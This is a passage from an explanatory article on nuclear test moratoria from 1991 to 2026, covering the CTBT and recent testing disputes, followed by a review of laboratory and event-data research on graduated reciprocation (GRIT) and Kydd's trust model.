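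Most of these measures required little sacrifice from the United States. The artillery shells had such a short range that many would have landed in newly reunited Germany. Bidgood and Revill report that the Navy was already interested in getting rid of the nuclear cruise missiles on its surface ships. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, had more doubts, because his staff believed that tactical weapons stationed abroad reassured America's allies.

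Gorbachev promised to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. He also took tactical weapons off ships, moved air-defence warheads into central storage, and took bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. He said he would cut strategic forces below the limits in START, the arms reduction treaty he and Bush had signed in July.

Bush had specifically asked for many of these steps. Osgood advised against this, but here it probably helped, since it gave Soviet officials a list to work through. In other respects Bush followed GRIT closely, and Bidgood counts his initiative as an example of it. Bush acted without waiting for an agreement, and on 28 January 1992, after the Soviet answer, he announced a second round of cuts. Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia, responded with his own cuts the next day.

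Bush may not have gone first. His initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), which has published declassified records of the exchange. On that view, Bush was reciprocating after a long delay.

### Why Moscow answered within days

Bush handled the announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had handled his 1985 test halt. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow on the morning of the speech, and Bush telephoned him later that day. According to Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, many senior Soviet officials still had to be persuaded that the offer was genuine.

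The economic crisis made persuasion easier. A Soviet defence official calculated later in October that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. The Soviet Union had also finished its latest round of weapons building, and the United States had largely finished its own, so neither had to stop much that it still wanted to do.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners held Gorbachev prisoner in Crimea for three days during a failed coup. The coup left Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, many of which were in republics about to become independent. Bidgood and Revill found no clear evidence that the same fear influenced Gorbachev's reply.

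Most of Gorbachev's list was very probably reciprocation, because it resembled Bush's so closely and came so soon after it. But the Soviet government was so short of money that it might have scrapped some of the weapons anyway.

The pledges were harder to check from abroad than a test halt is. They included no inspections, and neither government had to say how many weapons it started with, so neither side could check what the other did. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000. Russia had brought all the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics back to its own territory by May 1992, and later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, but he could not settle the matter without inspectors.

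### From Moscow to Paris and Washington

Bush had not asked for a test halt, and Gorbachev sacrificed little by adding one, because the Soviet Union had already lost its main test site. A protest movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov had been campaigning against tests in Kazakhstan since 1989, and on 29 August 1991 the republic's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site, Semipalatinsk. In late October Yeltsin issued his own decree halting tests for a year at the remaining site, Novaya Zemlya, and he continued the policy after the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

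France followed on 8 April 1992, when its new prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, told the National Assembly that France would hold no tests for the rest of the year. President François Mitterrand invited the other nuclear powers to do the same. France had carried out six tests in the Pacific in 1991. The Russian halt made stopping easier, but Mitterrand also had a domestic reason, because two green parties had just won about 14 percent of the vote in regional elections.

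Congress initiated the American halt. Bidgood and Revill, following an account by the physicist Frank von Hippel, write that Gorbachev's halt and Yeltsin's extension of it prompted members of both parties to introduce a bill for a one-year American halt. Bush opposed the bill and in July 1992 offered instead to limit American tests to six a year and use them only for safety and reliability. The Senate voted for a halt anyway on 3 August, by 68 to 26, enough to override a veto.

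The final version stopped all American tests until 1 July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 over the next three years, mainly to check safety improvements, and banned tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Congress put the measure in a spending bill that also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, where Bush needed votes in November. He signed the bill on 2 October 1992 but called the testing provision "highly objectionable". The United States had held its last test nine days earlier.

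Britain had to stop too, because it had tested only in Nevada since 1962 and had no site of its own. John Major's government had wanted to continue testing. Workers in Nevada had already put up a tower for Icecap, a joint test planned for the spring of 1993, and the tower is still standing.

Bill Clinton, who became president in January 1993, could have carried out the 15 tests. On 3 July he announced that he would not, and extended the halt to September 1994. He said that more tests would bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but would undercut American efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. Yeltsin extended the Russian halt the same month.

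### China and France keep testing

China had not joined the test halts. Clinton had warned that he would order preparations for American tests if another country tested first, and China tested on 5 October 1993. He ordered the preparations, but the United States did not test, and neither Russia nor France tested in reply. China held six more tests over the next three years, including one in May 1995, days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely.

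China had conducted far fewer tests than the United States or Russia, and its designers were working on smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles. After its last test, on 29 July 1996, China announced a moratorium that began the next day. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, marked the thirtieth anniversary by praising China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility", although China stopped testing only once its programme was complete.

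France broke its own halt after Jacques Chirac became president in May 1995. In June he announced eight more tests in the Pacific, which he said France needed to finish checking a new submarine warhead and to collect data for computer simulations. The first test, on 5 September 1995, set off riots in Tahiti, and people in several countries boycotted French wine. Chirac ended the series after the sixth test, on 27 January 1996, and closed the site permanently.

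### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

In late 1993 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously backed talks on a complete test ban. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that the talks opened in Geneva in January 1994 and made serious progress only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended in 1995, and that the French and Chinese announcements of further tests strained them. The halts helped the talks because most of the governments taking part had already stopped testing. The halts also gave the negotiators a deadline, since the American law banned tests from the end of September 1996.

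The nuclear powers disagreed about how large an explosion the treaty should allow. The Pentagon wanted to keep tests of up to 500 tons. In August 1995, within a day of each other, France and the United States backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Chirac did so while preparing France's last series of tests, which suggests that the series made a complete ban easier for him to accept.

India blocked the test ban treaty in August 1996 at the Geneva conference, which worked by consensus. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it objected to a clause that kept the treaty from taking effect until India ratified it. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

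The treaty is still not in force because of the clause that India disliked. It requires ratification by 44 listed states, which all had nuclear reactors at the time and took part in the talks. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The American Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Clinton needed 67 in favour. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that American weapons might become unreliable without testing.

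Support elsewhere is almost universal. A 179th state had ratified the treaty by September 2026, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant. The treaty's monitoring network is already running. KNDC, Kazakhstan's data centre for test monitoring, counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

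### What made the halts start and last

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for testing. In January 1992 President Bush stopped production of the last new American warhead, which was for submarine missiles, so American weapons designers had little left to test. But his government still held six tests that year and wanted to continue. China and France were also still testing years after the Cold War ended. Its end therefore made a halt possible in several countries but did not cause one.

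The Soviet halt of 1991 influenced Congress more than it influenced Bush, just as Gorbachev's earlier halt had influenced Congress more than Reagan. Moscow gave up far less in 1991 than in the earlier halt and achieved more, largely because members of Congress no longer had to fear that they were helping a dangerous enemy. Without the law Congress passed, Bush would have kept testing at least until he left office, and so would Britain.

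The example of other countries' halts probably mattered most in 1993. Clinton was free to test, and some of his officials wanted him to. Part of his stated reason for refusing was that other countries would resume testing, so the Russian and French halts gave him a reason to hold back. Yeltsin tied his extension of the Russian halt to what the other nuclear powers did. By then each government was keeping to its halt partly because the others were, and the halts survived China's tests because no government treated those tests as a reason to end its own halt.

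China's conduct is poor evidence that restraint by some states leads others to follow. It kept testing for years despite the restraint of the other four powers, and stopped when a treaty was about to make further tests much more awkward.

Computer simulation came too late to explain the first halts. Congress called for the American programme, stockpile stewardship, in late 1993, more than a year after the last American test. Scientists check computer models against data from old explosions and fire lasers at tiny capsules of fuel to study fusion. They also run subcritical experiments in Nevada, in which ordinary explosives crush plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories tell the president whether they need a real test, and so far they have not asked for one.

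Stewardship did help the halt last. Clinton could support a permanent ban in 1995 because his scientists had told him they could maintain the existing weapons without tests. Chirac said much the same after his final test series had supplied the data.

The American law, however, matters less than it did. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which met the condition for lifting the ban, so American presidents since then have refrained by choice. They have had good reason to, because a general halt preserves the American lead, as in 1958. The United States has held more than a thousand tests, over half the world's total, while China has held 45. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who say that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too, and would get a chance to catch up.

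### Withdrawals, threats and accusations since 2023

| Country | Last declared test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 24 October 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 | Ratified in 1998 |
| United States | 23 September 1992 | Signed in 1996, not ratified |
| France | 27 January 1996 | Ratified in 1998 |
| China | 29 July 1996 | Signed in 1996, not ratified |
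| India | 13 May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 30 May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 3 September 2017 | Not signed |

As of early December 2026, none of the five established nuclear powers has conducted a confirmed test since July 1996. But their governments talk about testing far more freely than they did a few years ago.

On 2 November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He said this put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and that Russia would not test unless the United States did. Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations.

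Donald Trump went further on 30 October 2025. Minutes before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he wrote online that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he had ordered. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to be about missiles. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nonetheless told his officials on 5 November to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

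Neither government has acted on these threats. The Energy Department has estimated in the past that a full American test with proper instruments would take two to three years to prepare. A simple explosion for show could come within months.

Trump justified the order by saying that Russia and China were testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, Associated Press, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). An American intelligence chief first made the charge against Russia in 2019. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity and was preparing more tests of less than a kiloton (Piotrowski, 2026, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*).

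The public evidence for the Chinese test is thin. American officials say it registered at magnitude 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, and have put its yield at about 10 tons. ThePrint reported that a station in Kazakhstan recorded something that day. In a statement on 17 February, Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, described two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so its data cannot show what caused them.

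The dispute has exposed a gap in the monitoring network. In October 2025 Floyd had said that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere" (CTBTO, 2025). In his first reply to the accusation against China, on 6 February, he put its detection limit at about 500 tonnes, which CTBTO (2026) compares to 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. A 10-ton explosion is about one-fiftieth of that limit. Firing a bomb in an underground cavity muffles the signal and makes a test even harder to detect. In 1966 American scientists fired a small bomb in a salt cavity in Mississippi and measured a signal roughly 70 times weaker than normal. At that ratio, a muffled test of 700 tons would look like an ordinary one of 10 tons.

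China has rejected the charge. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) that the network had detected nothing resembling a nuclear weapon test. This is true but does not clear China, since the network could easily have missed an explosion of the alleged size. China also called on the United States to renew the five powers' commitment to a moratorium.

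On-site inspectors might be able to settle the question, but they cannot go because the treaty is not in force. In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations blamed the treaty itself, calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). But the United States and China are among the nine countries whose refusal to ratify the treaty keeps it from entering into force. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, made this point that month in remarks published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026). He added that no state was openly violating the treaty, and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations.

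Governments could close part of the gap without the treaty. In April 2026 the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) suggested that the nuclear powers keep their moratoria and consult one another about activity at their former test sites. On 1 May France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on better ways to detect tests of any size. The United States is also working on detection on its own, and that autumn it blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

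American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss the 2020 event. CNN reported in October that China had proposed that each country visit the other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks or limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kimball was unimpressed, noting in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, had been holding a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

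## Tests of graduated reciprocation in the laboratory and in diplomatic records

It is hard to know how much one side's restraint influenced the other, because nobody can rerun 1963 without Kennedy's speech or 1986 without Gorbachev's halt. Psychologists can partly get around this by putting many people in the same conflict and varying only the opponent's strategy. Political scientists have used decades of news reports to score how the great powers treated one another, then looked for signs that one government was responding to another.

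### The usual experiment

In most experiments a person, often a college student, plays a few dozen rounds for points or small sums. The player believes the opponent is another person, but the experimenter has programmed the opponent's moves. In each round both sides normally choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the scores from Axelrod's tournament.

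| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | Player 3, opponent 3 | Player 0, opponent 5 |
| **Player defects** | Player 5, opponent 0 | Player 1, opponent 1 |

Axelrod (2000) defines the game by the order T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the payoff when both defect (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Theorists usually add that R must be greater than (S + T)/2 (here, 3 > 2.5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

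Cooperation is harder to achieve in this prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game, where a government that is sure its rival will stop testing wants to stop too. Trust is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma because a player who is sure the opponent will cooperate still earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

Cooperation can earn more than defection if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat and each round is followed by another with probability w. Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − w) on average over the whole game. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + w/(1 − w), which is less than cooperation earns if w is above one-half. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns 5/(1 − w²) on average, which is less than steady cooperation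 earns only if w is above two-thirds. Against an opponent who always cooperates, defecting every round earns the most however long the game lasts.

A GRIT player falls between these two opponents because it keeps making conciliatory moves for a while even if they go unanswered, but retaliates against some exploitation. A purely selfish player could therefore accept its early concessions without returning them. The experiments test whether people do this.

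The researchers hoped to learn about states. Keiffer and Deutsch's *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* reported work for the Office of Naval Research in the 1960s under a contract called "Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries".

### GRIT against other strategies

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran the best-known series of GRIT experiments. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four programs. The GRIT program stated its general intention, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. A competitive program also made announcements, but deceptive ones. The other two were tit-for-tat and a program that cooperated half the time.

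GRIT drew the most cooperation, from groups as well as individuals. The result for groups is useful because governments decide in groups. But if the groups and individuals were divided evenly among the programs, each program faced only eight of each. The tit-for-tat program also sent no messages, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of GRIT's moves from the effect of explaining them.

In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (1983), Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais later asked whether GRIT works only on people already inclined to cooperate. They classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. Each person first played ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time, which gave the pair a mixed history. For the next ten rounds, the opponent switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. In the last ten rounds, the opponent always cooperated.

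Cooperators and competitors both responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Constant cooperation failed even though it meant making the largest possible concession in every round, so generosity alone cannot explain GRIT's success. GRIT worked even on the competitors, who rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. This distrust resembles the suspicion that Osgood saw in Cold War governments.

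Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, described the game to 40 men and 40 women as an arms race and gave them six choices instead of two, so that they could disarm by degrees. The simulated opponent used GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation overall, and GRIT with communication did better than any other combination, so the version with communication may account for much of GRIT's lead. In a later experiment with 120 people and a similar six-choice game, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT gave no advantage over GRIT alone.

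In an earlier experiment, conciliatory strategies drew less cooperation than stricter ones. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, a review of research on how states respond to one another, describe this 1971 test by Wilson. Pairs of male college students believed they were playing against other pairs, but most were playing against a colleague of Wilson's who followed a script. Two of the scripts were softened forms of tit-for-tat that never defected more than two or three times in a row. Plain tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation, followed by a harsher strategy that defected twice for each defection. Wilson had expected the softened forms to do best because they could break out of a run of mutual defection.

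Wilson's conciliatory scripts were only rules for choosing moves, without the statements a GRIT player uses to explain why it is cooperating again after the opponent has defected. Without an explanation, the students may have taken the conciliatory moves as weakness or confusion. That would fit the failure of constant cooperation in Lindskold's 1983 experiment and GRIT's advantage when Betz allowed communication. It would also support Osgood's advice to present each step as part of a deliberate policy. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results, since Lindskold's 1983 players, unlike Wilson's, already had a mixed history with their opponent.

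Players facing real opponents sometimes cooperate first without being told to. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2022) compared individuals with two-person teams in prisoner's dilemmas that had no fixed last round, and recorded the teams' discussions to learn the reasons for their moves. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals and did so more consistently. Cooperation grew mainly because teams cooperated unilaterally in the hope that their opponents would follow. This is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of a voluntary test halt, although the experimenters had chosen payoffs that made cooperation fairly safe.

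When the researchers used a standard statistical method to estimate the teams' strategies from their moves alone, they got different answers from those in the teams' own conversations. The teams were improvising more than following fixed rules. An outsider who sees only what two governments did, without hearing their private discussions, can just as easily misread their strategies.

### Patience, mistakes and preferences

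Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1965 study in which Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had 70 pairs of people play 300 rounds. Players were about as likely to begin by defecting as by cooperating, and cooperation then became rarer. It recovered after a number of rounds, although nobody had told the players to conciliate. Two tired rivals may therefore move towards restraint on their own, so a strategy may not be the cause when they do. Researchers can account for this in the laboratory by including a comparison group, but there is no such group for the test halts.

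How much a player gains from patience depends on the other players. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. The more forgiving tit-for-two-tats would have won the first had it been entered, but it came 24th out of 63 in the second. A forgiving strategy does well against opponents who defect by mistake or only at the start, but loses to those who have learned to defect every other time. A government halts testing partly to find out which kind of rival it faces, and it needs to know this to decide how long to continue the halt.

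Mistakes strengthen the case for forgiveness. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, then over a long enough game they spend equal time in each of the four boxes of the table, even if accidents are rare. Each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 if neither made mistakes. In 1995 Wu and Axelrod ran tournaments in which one move in a hundred came out wrong. Crescenzi and colleagues report that a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes let a defection pass did best. At higher error rates, a "contrite" version that didn't retaliate when punished for its own mistakes did better.

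In the usual experiment on graduated reciprocation, players see exactly what the other side has done, which leaves out the problem of verification. The superpowers made mistakes when they tried to observe each other, as when American analysts confused Soviet earthquakes with explosions.

Laboratory games differ from a test halt most in what the players want. Experimenters choose payoffs that make mutual cooperation better for both sides than mutual defection, but a rival government may not see its choice that way. Theorists call the situation deadlock when a player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Crescenzi and colleagues cite a 1985 article in which George Downs and others found that answering in kind does not work against such a player, however often the game is repeated. Linking the dispute to another issue may still help.

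Reagan's policy on testing looks very much like deadlock, because he preferred both countries testing to neither testing as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev could not have predicted Reagan's response from the GRIT experiments, because no participant had such preferences. The experiments do suggest how to approach a rival who wants mutual restraint but distrusts the offer.

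The laboratory games also differ from real test halts in simpler ways. A student who loses a round loses a few points, but a leader whose rival keeps testing may be accused at home of endangering the country. The GRIT opponent in the 1983 experiment had ten rounds, perhaps within minutes, to show it could be trusted, whereas Gorbachev renewed his halt only about five times in almost nineteen months. Students also usually choose at the same moment as their opponent, while a government that sees a rival stop first already knows it can exploit the halt.

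### Turning diplomacy into numbers

Event data avoid the artificial setting of the laboratory. Researchers, or lately computers, go through news reports and record who did what to whom on which day. The Conflict and Peace Data Bank, or COPDAB, originally covered about 135 countries and drew on more than 70 sources. Its coders placed each event on a 15-point scale from close cooperation to war, and each point has a weight. A government's net cooperation towards another is the weighted total of its friendly acts in a period minus that of its hostile ones. If a trade agreement counted 20 and a formal protest 8, a month with one of each would score 12.

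The scores follow the broad history well. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff extended COPDAB's record of American and Soviet behaviour to cover 1948 to 1989. In their series, Soviet net cooperation towards the United States was lowest during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and nearly as low during the Cuban missile crisis. It was highest in November 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva.

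The monthly scores are much rougher. Schneider and colleagues compared theirs with another collection, the World Event/Interaction Survey, and the two often differed on how friendly a country had been in a given month. For January 1979 to June 1989, the correlation between them was 0.52 for Soviet behaviour and 0.61 for American behaviour, so each accounts for only about 27 percent of the monthly variation in the other on the Soviet side and about 37 percent on the American side.

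To look for answers, researchers ask whether one government's behaviour helps predict the other's next move. In its simplest form the equation is

A(t) = a + bA(t − 1) + cS(t − 1) + e(t)

where A(t) is American net cooperation towards the Soviet Union in month t, S(t − 1) is Soviet net cooperation towards the United States the month before, a is a constant, and e(t) is whatever the equation fails to predict. The number b measures inertia, the tendency of a government to go on behaving as it did. If c is positive, the United States tended to answer in kind.

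Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.3, and the Soviet Union is 10 points friendlier than usual for one month. American behaviour improves by 3 points the next month, 1.5 the month after and 0.75 the month after that. If Moscow does nothing further, the improvements add up to about 6 points, a little over half the size of the Soviet gesture.

A positive c can reflect returned hostility as well as returned restraint. Political scientists call both reciprocity, so a government that answers each insult with another has reciprocated in their sense, even though it has shown no more restraint than it otherwise would have.

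### Goldstein and Freeman's three-way study

Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) is the most ambitious study of this kind. It uses three sets of event data on relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing since 1948. Goldstein and Freeman used vector autoregression, which estimates a set of equations like the one above together, to examine how each power responded to the other two and whether, for example, Moscow changed its behaviour towards Beijing after Beijing grew friendlier with Washington.

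Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all tended to continue their past behaviour and to answer in kind. No government regularly met friendliness with hostility or became more accommodating after a threat. Crescenzi and colleagues add that the United States answered in kind more strongly than the Soviet Union. American reciprocity was consistent in the early decades and less so later, while Soviet reciprocity became more consistent. Goldstein and Freeman's later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), described the three powers' behaviour as a fairly stable mixture of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity.

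A short halt is harder to make succeed when governments change their behaviour slowly. If a government mostly continues what it did last month, a single gesture produces a small change that soon fades. Osgood's instruction to keep making gestures even when the rival doesn't reciprocate makes sense in this case, because the rival may be slow to respond rather than unwilling.

Goldstein and Freeman also used their equations to test strategies, including tit-for-tat and several forms of GRIT. The best was a progressive GRIT in which the initiator's cooperation grew steadily. Schneider and colleagues did not find this surprising. If the rival in the equations returns part of every friendly act, the strategy with the most friendly acts will get the most back. The simulation also assumes that the rival would keep its old habits after the initiator had changed its own, but a rival that saw concessions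 arriving every month might decide to wait for more.

The book also has case studies of six initiatives, from a Chinese one at the Bandung conference in 1955 to two by Gorbachev, one of them the 1985 test moratorium. It ends hopefully, with relations improving despite setbacks. Goldstein and Freeman thought the powers had learned enough to rule out a return to major hostility, a forecast that now looks wrong.

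### Studies that found less

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the superpowers reciprocated each other's actions at all. Crescenzi and colleagues adapt a table from Goldstein and Freeman that sorts studies of superpower relations into three groups of nearly equal size: those that found general reciprocity, those that found it in only some states, and those that found none.

In 1990 Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward examined the same three powers and disagreed with Goldstein and Freeman about the short run. They found that each government's past behaviour towards a rival explained its conduct better than the rival's latest moves did. In their account, two rivals have a normal level of friendliness or hostility, which drifts over years, and a crisis or gesture moves them away from it only temporarily. On this reading, the effect of a test halt that lasts a few months will soon fade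 unless the halt changes what each side regards as normal.

Patchen and Bogumil (1995), in *Testing Alternative Models of Reciprocity Against Interaction During the Cold War*, were even more sceptical. They tested three definitions of reciprocity. The most successful definition, in which each side adjusts according to how its own earlier conduct compared with its rival's, had only limited support. The three definitions seldom agreed about a particular year, so whether a researcher found reciprocity in that year could depend on the definition used. Patchen and Bogumil concluded that reciprocity was not a robust process between the superpowers and that it was most common when tension was high. This is discouraging for GRIT because much of what rivals exchange in tense periods is hostile.

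Some of this disagreement comes from timing. Gorbachev answered Bush's nuclear initiative of 27 September 1991 on 5 October, so the offer and reply fall in different months. If Bush had spoken a week later and Gorbachev had replied just as quickly, both would have fallen in October, and an equation relating each month's actions only to those of the month before would have missed the connection. *Timing Is Everything* (Klinenberg, Berman and Klor, 2025) examines a similar problem using five-minute records of violence between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017. The two sides usually responded within a day, so even daily totals could mislead. The paper shows that vector autoregression can overstate or understate a response, or even make retaliation look like restraint.

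Shorter periods would not remove the problem of common causes. The Cuban missile crisis gave both superpowers a reason to be friendlier in 1963. If one became friendlier a month before the other, the equations would treat the later change as a response, even if neither government had paid attention to the other's gestures. The wheat sale that followed the failed Soviet harvest would also count as cooperation. Event data can show that two governments' conduct moved together and in what order, but not what the later one would have done without the earlier one's gestures.

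Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, used event data to estimate how much conflict each superpower would absorb before it retaliated. The United States absorbed more than the Soviet Union, and both absorbed more after earlier cooperation. These findings give Osgood some support. An early gesture may be useful even if the rival does not return it, because it makes the rival slower to retaliate in the next quarrel.

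Answering in kind does not by itself bring peace. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, examined 12 pairs of states and other parties. They found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, but it did not predict whether relations improved in the long run.

### Gorbachev's initiatives in the data

Schneider and colleagues came closest to a direct statistical test of GRIT in the 1980s. They listed 21 Soviet steps between April 1985 and April 1989, nine of which concerned nuclear testing. They tested whether Soviet behaviour towards the United States was more cooperative in the months when Moscow announced these steps, after controlling for American behaviour and the Soviet Union's own habits.

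They found no significant effect, but Gorbachev's arrival in power did have one. Soviet net cooperation rose immediately and lastingly by about 35 points a month. They estimate that a 145-point improvement in American behaviour went with a change of the same size. The timing is uncertain, however, because a rise beginning in December 1984, three months before he took office, fits the data almost as well.

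This result is only limited evidence against GRIT. Schneider and colleagues were explaining Soviet conduct, but Osgood's theory is mainly about how the other side responds. They found that overall Soviet behaviour was no friendlier in the months of its announcements than expected from the general shift under Gorbachev, but their test cannot show whether the announcements affected US behaviour.

Event data also suit a test halt badly, because news reports don't record each test that a country forgoes. Gorbachev's halt appears in the list of 21 steps only as a handful of offers, announcements and extensions. In the months between them, he still refused to test while the United States continued testing. The analysis doesn't count this restraint, although it was the policy's greatest sacrifice.

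## Why some halts persuaded and others did not

Kennedy gave up very little when he stopped atmospheric tests in 1963, and the Soviet Union responded with conciliatory steps within days. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests for almost nineteen months, but the United States carried on testing. The size of the sacrifice therefore doesn't explain why the responses differed. Political scientists have a theory of why some gestures of restraint change a rival's mind, and it explains part of the difference.

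### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the theory into a mathematical model with two types of government. A trustworthy government has the preferences of an assurance game, so it would not take advantage of a rival that stopped arming. An untrustworthy government would rather keep arming while its rival holds back. Each government knows its own type but not the other's, and Kydd defines trust as the probability that one government assigns to the other being trustworthy.

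Suppose a trustworthy government, the receiver, is deciding how to respond to a rival's halt. It expects a trustworthy rival to hold back and an untrustworthy one to arm. The payoffs are those of the earlier assurance game: 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for arming against a restrained rival, 2 for mutual arming and 0 for restraint against an arming rival. With these payoffs, the receiver will hold back only if its trust, t, is above two-thirds.

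Now let trust start at 0.3. The rival announces a halt, and the receiver has to work out what this says about the rival's type. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new level of trust as

t′ = ta / (ta + (1 − t)b)

where a is the probability that a trustworthy government would have halted and b is the probability that an untrustworthy one would have. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, trust rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39, and the receiver keeps arming. If b is only 0.1, trust rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, and the receiver stops. To pass two-thirds from this starting point, b has to be below about 0.19.

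A trustworthy government's halt persuades a rival only when an untrustworthy government would have been unlikely to halt too. If a step is equally painful for both types, both are equally likely to take it, and the rival's trust does not change. A costly signal therefore has to be more painful for an untrustworthy government, usually because it gives up a chance to exploit the other side. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

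The starting level of trust also matters. The weak signal that raised trust from 0.3 to 0.39 would raise it from 0.6 to 0.69, which is just enough for the receiver to stop. If trust started at 0.1, even a halt that an untrustworthy government would make only one time in ten would raise it only to 0.5. The same halt can therefore persuade one government and not another, even if both reason correctly.

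### Steps that are safe but do not convince

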